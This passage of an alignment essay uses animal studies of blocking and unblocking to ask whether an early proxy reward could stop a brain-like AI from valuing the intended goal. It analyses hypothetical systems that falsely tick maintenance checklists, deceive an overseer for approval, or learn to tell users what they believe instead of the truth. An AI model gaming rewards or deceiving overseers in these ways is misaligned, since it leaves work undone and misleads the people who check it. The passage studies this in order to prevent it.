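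An author writing as Towards Keeperhood reaches a similar conclusion about honesty in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (January 2026). The example is a hypothetical chatbot whose value function learns from human ratings and can read the chatbot's internal thoughts. People mark down statements they recognise as false, so the value function might learn a kind of honesty, lowering its score whenever the text conflicts with the chatbot's own beliefs.

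However, the chatbot also has to predict how people will reply, so it probably represents what they believe as well. The value function could instead lower its score when the text conflicts with the user's beliefs. "Say what the user believes is true" is about as complex as honesty, and it predicts the ratings better. When a false statement goes unnoticed, the honesty pattern predicts a low rating but the actual rating is high, which weakens the pattern. A true statement that the user wrongly rejects may weaken it too. The user-belief pattern would replace honesty even if the system had learned honesty first, and the system might never learn honesty at all. This is a thought experiment about a simplified system, and its author warns that a real one may learn something messier.

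Byrnes distinguishes outer alignment, in which the reward signal agrees with what the designers intend, from inner alignment, in which the value function agrees with the reward signal. With a careful overseer, blocking is a failure of inner alignment, because the rewards are right but the value function would misjudge plans that involve the checklist or the work but not both. With the mistaken overseer, outer alignment fails because the rewards are flawed, and the value function learns them accurately.

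Whether more training helps depends on the rewards given when the proxy and the intended concept disagree. Accurate rewards can move value towards the intended concept, but rewards that follow the proxy move value away from it. One possible response, listed in Towards Keeperhood, is to teach good values early and stop training the value function before it learns to value reward itself. That could preserve the intended concept if the system learned it first, but if the system had already settled on a proxy, it would preserve the proxy instead.

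Designers who find that a system values ticked checklists should therefore look at its past rewards as well as its behaviour. The useful evidence comes from jobs where the checklist did not match the work. If the overseer rewarded the checklist on those jobs, the reward needs fixing, and changing the order of training would not help. If there were no such jobs, blocking is a possible explanation. To check this, the designers need a way to tell, independently of the overseer's original judgement, whether the work was done.

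## Whether blocking is reliable enough to support the argument

The argument's first premise is that one shared prediction error trains the values of all active concepts. Blocking is the best-known evidence that animals learn this way. However, a team that expected to reproduce blocking without trouble failed fifteen times, nearly fifty years after Kamin called it easy to reproduce.

### Fifteen failures in mice and rats

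Maes, Boddez and colleagues set out to find a dependable blocking procedure for research on the brain, and some of them had already published successful blocking experiments. *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (2016) reports every animal blocking study that its senior author, Tom Beckers, had run or supervised since 2004, except for two early failures with incomplete records.

Each experiment had two groups. The blocking group learned that cue A predicted an outcome, while the control group learned that a different cue, B, predicted it. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X, followed by the outcome. Finally, the experimenters presented X alone. If A had blocked learning about X, the blocking group should have responded less to X than the control group did.

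| Experiments | Animals | Outcome | Animals per group | Cues A and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Mice | Foot shock | 10–12 | A light and a tone |
| 5–6 | Rats | Foot shock | 12 | Two sounds |
| 7–10 | Rats | Foot shock | 4 | Two sounds |
| 11–14 | Rats | Food | 6 or 12 | Two sounds |
| 15 | Rats | Food | 30 | A sound and a light |

None of the fifteen experiments produced a statistically significant blocking effect. The last was an exact repeat of a published experiment. The team registered its plan in advance and used enough rats to have a more than 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one.

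The combined results were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. But when Maes and colleagues added eleven blocking effects from their own earlier papers, the evidence favoured blocking by more than 100 to 1. They concluded that blocking is real but harder to obtain than textbooks suggest, and that nobody knows exactly which conditions it requires. They also suspected that researchers had published their successes but not their failures.

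Some published successes may overstate blocking because of the controls they used. Kamin's main control group received fewer shocks than the blocked group, although the results from his reverse-order group partly answer this objection. In the monkey experiment by Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, the control picture B first appeared without juice. That may have made B compete less with Y when the two were later shown together, so the monkeys could have learned more than usual about Y as well as less than usual about X.

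In most of the fifteen experiments, both groups responded strongly to X, so the animals had learned about the new cue even though the old one already predicted the outcome. If a brain-like AGI learned this way, it would come to value finished work even though it had valued ticked checklists first, and the argument would fail.

In experiments 2, 3 and 15, both groups responded weakly to X, the added cue. The rats in experiment 15 did learn about the light once it was the only cue before food, so the team thinks the sound had overshadowed it in both groups. This kind of failure to find blocking would not help AGI designers, because the added cue gains little value whichever cue the animal learns first.

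### The dispute over similar cues

In a 2017 reply, *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, the psychologist Fabian Soto argued that most of these results should be expected. Ten of the experiments used two sounds as A and X, and several newer theories hold that animals tend to treat similar cues presented together as a single whole. A click combined with a hiss may seem partly like a new sound, so only some of the click's strength carries over to the combination. The outcome is then still somewhat surprising, and the animal still has something to learn. The Rescorla-Wagner rule instead assumes that all of the click's strength carries over.

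Soto set aside the three experiments in which even the control animals barely responded to X, since they left no room for a lower response. He thought the results of the other two, both with mice, could be due to chance, or to tones being so noticeable that a light could hardly block them. He also cited a study in which a light blocked a sound in mice only if training with the light continued well after the mice's responses had levelled off.

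*Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (Maes, Krypotos and colleagues, 2018) rejected this explanation. Many published experiments had found blocking with two sounds, and the models Soto cited predict no blocking at all only if animals treat the combination as a whole to an extreme degree. The models don't specify in advance when this will happen. Two of the three models also predict a weak response to X in both groups, but the animals trained with two sounds had responded strongly.

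Maes and colleagues calculated that if each of the ten experiments had a 70 percent chance of detecting blocking, the chance of missing it in all ten was below 0.01 percent. However, they based the 70 percent on published effect sizes, which they suspect are inflated. If they are right, the experiments were more likely to miss blocking than this calculation implies.

Both sides acknowledged that they knew of no study in rodents that directly tested whether using cues from the same sense weakens blocking. The few studies in bees suggest that similarity matters little. Soto's explanation is therefore plausible but still needs testing. He makes a stronger point when he notes that the evidence for a shared prediction error never came from blocking alone. It also comes from overshadowing and from studies of how people and animals learn categories, among other sources. The fifteen failures are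 a reason to doubt that blocking will appear in any particular system, but they are weaker evidence against a shared prediction error.

Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list several conditions that weaken overshadowing in one type of fear experiment, including long training and an unreliable link between cue and outcome. If long training also weakened blocking in a brain-like AGI, an early proxy's advantage would shrink over time, contrary to the simple rule. Kamin found that blocking did not weaken when he tripled the number of trials with both cues, but even his longest training was very short compared with an AGI's.

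### When the proxy and the intended concept share features

The maintenance system's two concepts, "the checklist is ticked" and "the work is done", could overlap as two sounds can. A world-model builds its concepts out of simpler patterns, and both of these concepts might include the pattern of a job ending. If the value function takes these patterns as its inputs, some of the value the system learns for one concept also applies to the other.

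Suppose there are three features. "Ticks on the page" belongs only to the ticked checklist, "the repair holds" belongs only to finished work, and "the job is ending" belongs to both. All three start with a value of zero and have the same learning rate. The shared feature counts once even when both concepts are active, and training continues until the system correctly predicts the reward of 1.

At first only the checklist concept exists, so "ticks on the page" and "the job is ending" each gain a value of 0.5. When the concept of finished work forms, all three features are active on every job, but the prediction is already 1, so "the repair holds" stays at 0. A plan to do a repair at a site with no checklist still scores 0.5, because it includes the end of the job.

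If the system had learned both concepts together from the start, each feature would have a value of one third and the same plan would score 0.67. The usual test for blocking would therefore find a difference of only 0.17. Without the shared feature, the difference would be 0.50. More overlap makes it smaller still:

| Number of shared features | Score for a repair alone, checklist learned first | Score for a repair alone, both learned together | Difference |
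|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

An experimenter with a dozen animals per group could easily miss a difference of 0.05. So in this simple model, strong overlap can make blocking seem to disappear, much as Soto suggests, even though a single shared error still drives all the learning.

The overlap does not make the system honest, however. If it learned the checklist first, ticking the boxes scores 1 whether or not it does the repair, so if the repair takes any effort, false ticking is the better plan. In the system that learned both concepts together, with one shared feature, doing the repair adds 0.33 to the score. To find out whether a proxy has blocked the intended concept, designers should compare the score for the proxy alone with the score for both concepts together. Testing the intended concept by itself, as the animal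 experiments do, could give false reassurance.

The system might instead treat "a ticked checklist on a finished job" as a single new cue. If only 60 percent of the checklist's value carried over to that cue, the first prediction would be 0.6, leaving an error of 0.4. Finished work could gain some of that 0.4. But if the new cue gained all of it, honest work would score 1, the same as false ticking, and the system would again choose between them by effort.

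### What people infer about causes

In experiments with people, blocking also depends on participants' beliefs about causes. Thorwart and Livesey (2016), in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, describe a typical task in which participants see that a patient has an allergic reaction after eating apples. Later the patient reacts to apples with beans, and to carrots with dates. Participants often rate beans as a less likely cause than carrots or dates, although all three foods preceded a reaction equally often.

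A shared prediction error would produce this result, but people could also reach it by reasoning that if beans caused a reaction too, apples and beans together would have caused a worse one than apples alone. This inference assumes that the effects of foods add up and that the reaction could have been worse. For example, if apples alone cause a reaction of 5 on a scale of 10, and apples with beans also cause a 5, then beans are probably harmless. But if apples alone cause a 10, the second meal gives no information about beans.

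*Forward and backward blocking of causal judgment is enhanced by additivity* (Lovibond, Been and colleagues, 2003) reports two experiments that tested the first assumption. In an ordinary allergy task, participants showed only weak blocking when they saw one food alone before seeing both together, and none when the order was reversed. After training on how effects add up, they showed strong blocking in both orders. The basic Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain blocking in the reverse order, because it leaves the strength of an absent cue unchanged.

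These results left open which of the two assumptions mattered, because the training also showed participants that a stronger outcome was possible. In *Outcome Additivity and Outcome Maximality Influence Cue Competition in Human Causal Learning*, Beckers, De Houwer and colleagues (2005) tested the assumptions separately over several experiments and found that each influences blocking. In the last experiment, participants learned whether effects add up only after the blocking training, and the information influenced blocking in a similar way. Beckers and colleagues took this as support for the view that people learn that the blocked cue went with the outcome, and decide that it was not a cause only when asked.

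Rats may be sensitive to similar information. Maes and colleagues cite a 2006 report, also by Beckers, in which rats showed less blocking after training that suggested effects do not add up.

A brain-like AGI would presumably reason at least as well as the participants in these studies. In the maintenance example, an approved job always brings the largest possible reward, so the system could not conclude that finished work is irrelevant just because it adds no reward. It would have to consider that the overseer might be rewarding ticks, finished work or both. From its general knowledge of why people hire maintenance workers, it would then have strong reason to think that the work matters. An early proxy is therefore unlikely to stop such a system from working out what its overseer wants.

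### Whether knowing changes valuing

Byrnes's account implies that the system could reach the right conclusion and still want ticked checklists, much as Byrnes has read about cocaine without coming to want it.

The example comes from one person's introspection about an unusual case. Cocaine acts directly on the brain's dopamine system, so it may be a poor guide to how people come to value ordinary things. In daily life, information often immediately changes what people want. A diner who hears that the mushrooms on her plate are poisonous no longer wants to eat them, even though she has never been poisoned.

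Byrnes's model can explain this reaction too. The thought of eating the mushrooms now includes the concept of poison, which already has a very low value. Information can therefore change a plan's score by linking the plan to something the system already likes or dislikes. If the maintenance system valued the overseer's approval, it would score finished work highly once it learned that finished work brings approval. But it would value the work only as a means to approval, which it could get just as well by deceiving the overseer. If the system valued only ticked checklists, knowing what the overseer wanted would not make it value finished work even as a means.

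An experiment on involuntary responses is harder to reconcile with a strict separation between knowing and valuing. Mitchell and Lovibond (2002), in *Backward and forward blocking in human electrodermal conditioning*, measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, which rises when they sweat. They found that blocking required people to assume that outcomes add up. Byrnes could reply that this belief about causes changed what people expected, and that the expected outcome already had a learned link to sweating. Even so, the result shows that reasoning can affect involuntary responses as well as verbal judgements.

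The evidence against Byrnes would be stronger if information alone led a person to value something for its own sake, and to keep valuing it, with no link to anything they already valued. This would be hard to show in people, because they value so many things that researchers could nearly always find some link. It would be easier to test in an artificial system, where researchers could provide new facts without new rewards and measure whether the value function's scores changed.

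The designers of an AGI could also close the gap deliberately. Some reinforcement-learning programs train their value functions on imagined events, using rewards predicted by a learned model. Such a program could imagine a good repair with no checklist, predict that the overseer would approve, and raise the value of finished work without doing the job. This would help only if the model predicted the overseer's reaction correctly, and a model trained on the same jobs could also have learned to rely on the checklist. In Byrnes's picture of the brain, the steering part usually gives no new verdict on an imagined job, so there is no prediction error to learn from.

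Byrnes does think a person who dislikes something can probably learn to like it by thinking the right thoughts at the right time, though not easily. He also thinks an AGI might be able to edit its own value function. But either method requires a reason to want the change, and a system that values ticked checklists may have none.

Reasoning could make blocking worse. Thorwart and Livesey discuss the possibility that the brain combines reasoned and learned expectations into a single prediction. If that prediction determined the error, a system that had worked out exactly when the overseer would press the button would have no prediction error when the reward came. Finished work would then gain no value, even if the checklist's learned value were low. Byrnes's account avoids this problem because the error depends on the value function's own prediction, not on everything the system knows.

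### Order effects in artificial networks

The clearest recent evidence from machines is Brown and Young's 2026 experiment, in which maze-running agents still assigned some value to features of their first goal after training on a second. This makes it more plausible that an early proxy would persist in artificial systems, however the dispute about rats is resolved. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be in a brain-like AGI, because that depends partly on how the network is built.

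Under the simple rule, two concepts with equal learning rates share the remaining prediction error equally, but they may not in a network with several layers. Suppose each concept affects the prediction through its own chain of two adjustable connections, which start out equally strong. The concept's value is the product of the two strengths. The learning signal for each connection is multiplied by the strength of the other, so a concept that already has a high value gains value faster.

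Suppose the ticked checklist has reached a value of 0.49 when finished work enters with a value of 0.01. The two values would end at 0.74 and 0.26 under the simple rule. With two-connection chains and small updates, both values grow by the same factor and end at 0.98 and 0.02, so a short head start produces almost complete blocking.

If the two concepts instead feed into the same later connection, finished work benefits from the strength the checklist has already built up there. Finished work gains far more than 0.01, though still less than half of the remaining error. Two networks could therefore receive the same jobs and rewards in the same order and still differ greatly in how much they value finished work.

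## Correcting with a larger reward or a separate reward signal

An early proxy blocks the intended concept by leaving no prediction error to learn from. Designers who discovered the problem could try to create a new error while the intended concept was active, most simply by making the reward larger. When a change in the outcome lets the added cue gain value, psychologists call the effect unblocking.

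### A stronger shock

Kamin produced unblocking by strengthening the shock partway through training. His rats had sixteen trials in which a noise preceded a 1-milliampere shock, then eight in which the noise and a light together preceded a 4-milliampere shock. When he presented the light alone, their median suppression ratio was .14, compared with .45 for rats that had received the weaker shock throughout. A lower ratio means more fear, so the rats given the stronger shock had learned about the light.

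To check whether strong shocks had simply made the rats afraid of everything, Kamin gave another group eight trials with the noise and eight with both cues, all with the 4-milliampere shock. Their ratio was .36, which did not differ reliably from .45. These rats feared the light less than the unblocked rats did, despite receiving twice as many strong shocks, so the increase in the shock mattered more than its strength.

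Kamin's experiment leaves open two questions that matter for a correction. He did not return to the weaker shock before the test, so nobody knows whether the light would have kept its effect if he had. The experiment also doesn't show whether the rats came to fear the noise more. Before the shock changed, they had already almost stopped pressing the bar during the noise, so their pressing had little room to drop further.

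### Doubling the reward and restoring it

Suppose the maintenance system gives a ticked checklist a value of 1 and finished work a value of 0, and both concepts are active on every job. The designers double the reward for an approved job to 2. The value function still predicts 1, so the error is 1, and over the following jobs the value of each concept rises by 0.5. If the designers later restore the reward to 1, the prediction is too high, and both values fall back to their earlier levels. The last two columns of the table compare plans, counting 0.1 for the effort of a real repair.

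| Stage | Value of "the checklist is ticked" | Value of "the work is done" | Score for false ticking | Score for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Reward of 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Reward of 1 again | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

While the larger reward lasts, the system prefers to do the repair. Designers could easily conclude that the correction had worked and restore the old reward, which would bring back the old preferences.

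The values return exactly to their earlier levels only if they add up to a single prediction, both concepts are active throughout the training, and each concept's share of a loss equals its share of a gain. The concepts do not need equal learning rates. If the value of finished work changed three times as fast as the checklist's, it would rise to 0.75 and then fall back to 0. Slower learning from losses would not prevent this return, as long as the slowdown was equal for both concepts.

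Finished work could also gain much less than half of the increase, even while the larger reward lasted. In the network described earlier, where each concept acts through its own chain of two connections, both values grow by the same factor. If the proxy's value were 0.98 and finished work's were 0.02, doubling the reward would raise them to 1.96 and 0.04, so almost all of the increase would go to the proxy.

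The designers could instead leave the reward high. With a permanent reward of R, the value of a ticked checklist settles at (R + 1)/2 and that of finished work at (R − 1)/2. At a reward of 10, these values are 5.5 and 4.5, and the system would do even a very laborious repair rather than falsely tick that one checklist. But it would also value ticked checklists far more than before. If it could falsely tick two lists in the time one repair takes, and the scores of separate jobs add up, the two false lists would score R + 1 and the honest job only R. Cheating would therefore score higher at any size of reward, at least until the overseer caught it and withheld the reward.

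### When the poorer predictor changes more

These calculations assume that concepts with equal learning rates share each error equally, however much value they already have. Robert Rescorla, who helped devise the rule, later found evidence against this assumption.

It is hard to compare how much two cues gain from training when they start from different levels, because an animal that already responds strongly to one may be unable to show much increase. In four experiments, Rescorla (2001, *Unequal associative changes when excitors and neutral stimuli are conditioned in compound*) trained a cue that already predicted food together with a neutral one. In outline, the method uses two established cues, A and C, and two neutral cues, B and D. The experimenter presents A and B together, followed by food, and then compares the animals' responses to two new pairs, A with D and B with C. Each pair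 combines an established cue with a neutral one and includes one cue from the recent training, so the two pairs should produce equal responses if A and B gained equally. The animals responded more to B with C, which suggests that the neutral cue, B, had gained more.

Rescorla (2000), in *Associative changes in excitors and inhibitors differ when they are conditioned*, had made the same kind of comparison between an established food cue and a cue that signals no food. The no-food cue changed more when food followed both cues, and the established cue weakened more when food did not follow. In each case, the cue whose own prediction was further from what happened changed more.

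Rescorla therefore proposed multiplying the shared prediction error by a second error for each cue, based on what that cue predicts alone. Blocking would still occur, because the product is close to zero whenever the shared error is, but partial blocking would be weaker. If the checklist had reached 0.49 when "the work is done" formed, finished work would end at 0.34 instead of 0.26.

Rescorla's change also makes the larger reward look more promising at first. If the second error is the size of the gap between the reward and the concept's own value, doubling the reward takes the checklist to 1.33 and finished work to 0.67. But returning the reward to 1 takes them to about 1.1 and −0.1, which leaves finished work slightly below its starting value. As both values fall, the checklist's value gets closer to 1 while that of finished work moves further below it, so finished work becomes the poorer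 predictor and loses more value.

A temporary halt to all reward would work better under this rule. The checklist would gradually lose its value, while finished work, which predicted no reward and received none, would stay at 0. When the rewards resumed, both concepts would start from about the same point and each would end near 0.5. Under the original rule, the halt takes them to 0.5 and −0.5, and resuming the rewards returns them to 1 and 0. During the halt, however, the overseer would be refusing to reward good work, and the system would lose its reason to do any.

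It is unclear whether explaining Rescorla's results requires the second error. Chan, Westbrook and Holmes (2021) defended the original rule in *Protecting the Rescorla-Wagner (1972) theory* by questioning how a cue's strength translates into behaviour. If each cue in a pair adds its own amount of responding, and this amount levels off as the cue's strength rises, then an equal gain in strength would increase responding more for the weaker cue.

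They were replying to Spicer and colleagues, who had explained unequal changes in people's judgements about causes differently, arguing that people protect beliefs they already hold with confidence and revise the ones they are less sure of. The two explanations share several predictions, so they are hard to tell apart by experiment. An AGI's designers would at least know which update rule they had written, but they would still have to work out how it behaved in a large network.

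### An artificial prediction error

A larger reward is only one way to create a prediction error. Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, left the reward unchanged and stimulated rats' dopamine neurons when it arrived. They gave the rats a gene that makes these neurons fire in response to light, and implanted an optical fibre above the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons.

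The rats first learned that a 30-second sound meant they could get sugar water at a port in the wall. After 14 or 15 daily sessions of ten trials, the experimenters added a flashing light to the sound for four more days. The sugar water stayed the same, so the sound should have blocked learning about the light. In one group, a one-second burst of laser pulses stimulated the dopamine neurons each time the sugar water arrived. A second group received the pulses between trials. A third group received the pulses with the sugar water but lacked the genetic change that let the neurons respond to the laser.

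The next day, the experimenters presented the flashing light alone, with no sugar water and no stimulation. On the first trial, rats in the first group spent significantly more time at the port than rats in either control group. Averaged over three trials, the difference among the groups was just short of significant (p = 0.055). In the team's earlier demonstration of ordinary blocking with the same procedure, the difference was clear over three trials but not on the first. The result supports a causal role for dopamine in unblocking, but it comes from only 28 rats and depends partly on which trials one counts.

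In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, adding a fixed amount to the prediction error has the same effect as adding it to the reward. The rule therefore predicts that the stimulation raised the value of both the sound and the light, and that further training with sugar water alone would reverse both gains, but the experiment tested neither prediction.

In another experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar water with plain water. Rats normally lose interest in the cue when this happens, but rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated as the water arrived kept going to the port much more than the controls. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached it faster than the controls. An added error can evidently help preserve a response that would otherwise fade. An artificial error sent to a value function could likewise help preserve a proxy.

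The stimulation might have unblocked learning by making the sugar water more attractive. To test this, the team paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally, and found no change in preference. They also thought it unlikely that the rats had learned about the stimulation as a second reward, because that would require a separate prediction error for each cue, and such errors would not produce blocking.

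But a second reward does not require a separate error for each cue. A brain could calculate one error for sugar water and another for stimulation, with all the cues present sharing each error. The sound would still block learning that the light signals sugar water, but both cues could gain value from the stimulation. Steinberg and colleagues also objected that dopamine neurons did not seem to distinguish between rewards by their sensory qualities, but later experiments have weakened this objection.

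### A different reward of equal worth

In identity unblocking, the kind of reward changes but its worth does not. McDannald, Schoenbaum and colleagues (2011) taught rats that particular visual cues predicted particular kinds and amounts of food. They then added new sounds and changed either the kind or the amount. Healthy rats learned about the sounds in both cases. If rats learned only from errors in predicting total worth, changing the kind of food should have taught them nothing about the sounds. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, impaired learning when the kind changed but not when the amount changed.

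Takahashi, Schoenbaum and colleagues (2017) looked for a corresponding signal in dopamine neurons. They gave rats two flavours of milk that the rats liked about equally, and found that the neurons responded when the flavour changed unexpectedly. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* that the activity of a group of these neurons also carries information about which sensory event the animal had failed to predict.

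The rats in an identity-unblocking experiment may only be learning a fact, though. A rat that learns that a sound predicts a certain food can approach the food because it already likes it. In Byrnes's terms, its world-model has changed, but its value function may not have. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues, with and without rewards. The rats associated the cues with the events that followed, but the cues did not gain value of their own. The flashing light in the Steinberg laser experiment may likewise have become a sign of sugar water without becoming valuable in itself.

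Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward. So identity unblocking shows that an animal can learn from more than one kind of error, but not that each kind of reward trains its own value function. Programmers could build a machine with a separate value function for each kind of reward, whether or not brains have them.

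### Several signals, each with its own value function

Byrnes proposed such a design in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021), though not as a remedy for blocking. He expects an AGI's reward to be a sum of distinct parts, such as a reward for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. The programmers would send each part to the system separately, and a separate value function would learn to predict each one. The system would add the predictions only when comparing plans.

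Byrnes wanted designers to be able to see which part of the reward made a plan attractive and to remove a mistaken part at once. After an ordinary change of reward, old habits and preferences fade slowly. In his example, a person who started watching football years ago to fit in with friends suddenly stops getting any satisfaction from being admired. That person may keep watching for some time, until the loss has spread back through everything that depended on that satisfaction. With separate value functions, designers could give the unwanted part a weight of zero.

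Separate value functions could also remove a proxy's head start. Suppose the designers of the maintenance system add a second button with its own value function, and the overseer presses both buttons after each properly finished job. The old value function already predicts the first button's reward fully, so it has no error. The new one starts at zero for both finished work and the checklist, so its first error is 1, and each concept can gain 0.5 from the new reward.

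While both signals count, the system behaves exactly as if the designers had doubled a single reward. The designs differ once the designers turn off the old signal:

| Signals in use | Value of "the checklist is ticked" | Value of "the work is done" |
|---|---|---|
| Old signal only | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Both signals, in either design | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New signal only, one shared value function | 1.0 | 0.0 |
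| New signal only, separate value functions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a shared value function, turning off the old reward creates a negative prediction error, which undoes what finished work gained. The designers can avoid that error by using separate value functions and discarding the old predictions. Finished work then keeps its value of 0.5, the same value it would have had if the system had learned both concepts before the first reward.

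The designers must remove the old signal to get this benefit. Byrnes also suggests that a system could score a plan by the lowest of its separate values, so that it acts only when every part of the reward supports the plan. In the maintenance example, a repair at a site with no checklist would score 0 on the old value function and 0.5 on the new one. The lowest score is 0, so the old proxy would still prevent the repair.

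A proxy can gain value from the new signal for the same reason that it gained value from the old one. The checklist is still active whenever the reward arrives, and the new value function cannot distinguish reward for the repair from reward for the checklist. With equal learning rates, the proxy gets half the value. If a row of ticks is more noticeable and has four times the learning rate of the finished repair, it gets 0.8, as in overshadowing. A plan to tick the boxes falsely would then score 0.8, and the system would do the repair only if the effort were below 0.2.

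Old habits of thought may also help the proxy. Byrnes separates the value function from the learned tendencies that determine which thoughts come up. His proposal leaves those tendencies unchanged, so old plans would still occur to the system after the change, even if it then rejected them. A system that has spent months thinking about checklists would probably keep thinking about them, so the concept would still be active when the new rewards arrived.

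Evidence from rats suggests that expectations about one kind of outcome can affect learning about another. *An appetitive conditioned stimulus enhances fear acquisition and impairs fear extinction* reports that rats learned to fear a cue more when it preceded a shock together with a cue for sugar water than together with a neutral cue. They also learned to fear the sugar-water cue more than a familiar neutral cue presented with it. Programmers could calculate the error for each outcome separately, but this would not be enough to prevent such effects if the value functions shared other machinery.

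Byrnes expects the extra value functions to add little overhead, perhaps a few percent. A neural network can keep the overhead low by having several outputs share its earlier layers, but those layers would already have adapted to the old reward. Suppose that, after training on the old signal, they pass on the checklist strongly and finished work only weakly, so that the old values are 0.98 and 0.02. In the two-connection network, if the earlier connections stay fixed and only the connections to the new output learn, the new signal splits in the same proportions, and finished work again gets only 0.02. To give finished work an equal start, the designers would need to train a new path from the world-model's concepts to the new value function, which would add more overhead than an extra output.

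## Correcting with surprise

If a larger reward raises the value of every active concept, a smaller one should lower those values. In the 1970s, however, psychologists found that rats could learn about an added cue when the outcome suddenly became smaller, as if the surprise mattered more than whether the outcome grew or shrank. If a brain-like AGI learned the same way, its designers might get it to learn about the blocked, intended concept without raising the reward.

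### The missing second shock

Anthony Dickinson, Geoffrey Hall and Nicholas Mackintosh reported the effect in 1976. They taught rats that a cue came before two electric shocks, eight seconds apart, and then added a second cue. Pearce and Hall (1980) describe the results in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*. Rats that still received both shocks failed to learn about the added cue, which is ordinary blocking. Rats that received only the first shock when the two cues came together learned to fear the added cue, even though it came with fewer shocks than they expected.

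Dickinson and colleagues also produced unblocking by adding an unexpected second shock, and *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem* lists a change in the shock's location as another cause. In the 1980s, Peter Holland found unblocking in rats after food was reduced, so the effect is not limited to shocks.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can explain the effect of the extra shock but not that of the missing one. Suppose two shocks can support a total strength of 1, and one shock can support 0.6. The old cue has a strength of 1 and the added cue starts at 0, so leaving out the second shock gives an error of −0.4. The two cues share the loss, and the added cue ends at −0.2. A cue with negative strength signals less shock than usual, so it should make the rats less afraid. Temporal-difference learning can't explain the effect either, because the first shock arrives as predicted and causes no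 error, and the only error, eight seconds later, is negative.

Cutting the reward of a maintenance system that followed the simple rule would make cheating more attractive relative to honest work. Suppose the overseer gives a reward of 1 through two button presses worth 0.5 each, and the designers cancel the second press once the system has formed the concept "the work is done". The value of a ticked checklist falls from 1 to 0.75, and that of finished work falls from 0 to −0.25. If the effort of a repair lowers the score by 0.1, false ticking scored 1 and honest work 0.9 before the cut. They now score 0.75 and 0.40, so the advantage of cheating has grown from 0.1 to 0.35.

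### Two theories of attention

Two theories explain the missing-shock result by letting a cue's learning rate change with experience. The Rescorla-Wagner rule normally keeps this rate fixed. Psychologists call the rate the cue's associability, or the attention it receives.

Mackintosh published the first theory in 1975. He proposed that animals pay more attention to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present:

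ΔV_A = α_A (λ − V_A)

- α_A rises if |λ − V_A| < |λ − V_X|
- α_A falls if |λ − V_A| ≥ |λ − V_X|

Here V_A, α_A and λ mean the same as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, V_X is the combined strength of the other cues, and the vertical bars mean absolute value. Each cue learns from its own error, so without the changes in attention there would be no blocking. An added cue learns normally on its first trial, but it predicts the outcome less well than the old cue, so its learning rate falls and it gains little afterwards. An unexpected change in the outcome makes the old cue a less accurate predictor, so the added cue loses less attention and can go on learning.

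John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed almost the opposite. In their theory, animals stop attending to cues whose consequences they can already predict, and attend to cues that a surprise has recently followed:

α_A on this trial = |λ − ΣV| on the previous trial

ΔV_A = S_A α_A λ

S_A is a fixed number for how noticeable the cue is, and ΣV is again the total prediction. The outcome can still produce learning however well the animal predicts it. Learning stops because the learning rates of all the cues, including the old one, fall to zero. A new cue has no previous trial, so the formula does not set its first learning rate, and Pearce and Hall leave that value open.

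On this theory, the missing second shock keeps the added cue's learning rate above zero for the next trial. The first shock still arrives on that trial, and the cue gains strength from it. Pearce and Hall add that the cue should come to signal that the second shock will not come, which would reduce fear. They assume the first shock has the larger effect because it comes so soon after the cue.

| Situation | Rescorla-Wagner | Mackintosh | Pearce and Hall |
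|---|---|---|---|
| First trial with the added cue, same outcome | Almost no learning | Normal learning | Normal learning |
| Later trials, same outcome | Almost no learning | Little learning | No learning |
| Outcome unexpectedly smaller | Cue becomes a sign of less | Learning continues | Learning continues |
| New training with the cue alone, after blocking | As fast as for a new cue | Slower | Slower until a surprise |

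### Surprise affects the next trial

The first row of the table separates the simple rule from both attention theories. In 1975 Mackintosh gave rats a single trial with an added cue. They learned as much about it as rats that had never been trained on the old cue, but learned nothing more from further trials. The simple rule cannot explain the normal learning on the first trial, because the rats fully expected the shock. But the crickets showed blocking after only one trial, so this result may not hold for all animals.

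In 1977, Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton tested when a surprise takes effect. Six groups of rats had four trials in which a light preceded a shock, then one or two trials with a tone added to the light. On some of these trials, an unexpected second shock came ten seconds after the first.

The extra shock made no difference to how much rats learned about the tone if they had only one trial with it. Among rats that had two trials, those that received the extra shock on the first learned significantly more, but an extra shock on the second had no effect. The surprise therefore increased learning on the following trial, not on the trial when it happened. Under the simple rule, a bigger outcome should have increased learning straight away.

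Both attention theories can explain this delay, but another experiment favours Pearce and Hall's. Pearce and Hall taught rats that a tone preceded a weak shock, then made the shock stronger. These rats learned about the stronger shock more slowly than rats whose earlier training had used a light instead of the tone. This is a problem for Mackintosh's theory, in which the tone should have gained attention as the best available predictor of the weak shock. Pearce and Hall's explanation is that the rats had stopped attending to the tone because they knew what followed it.

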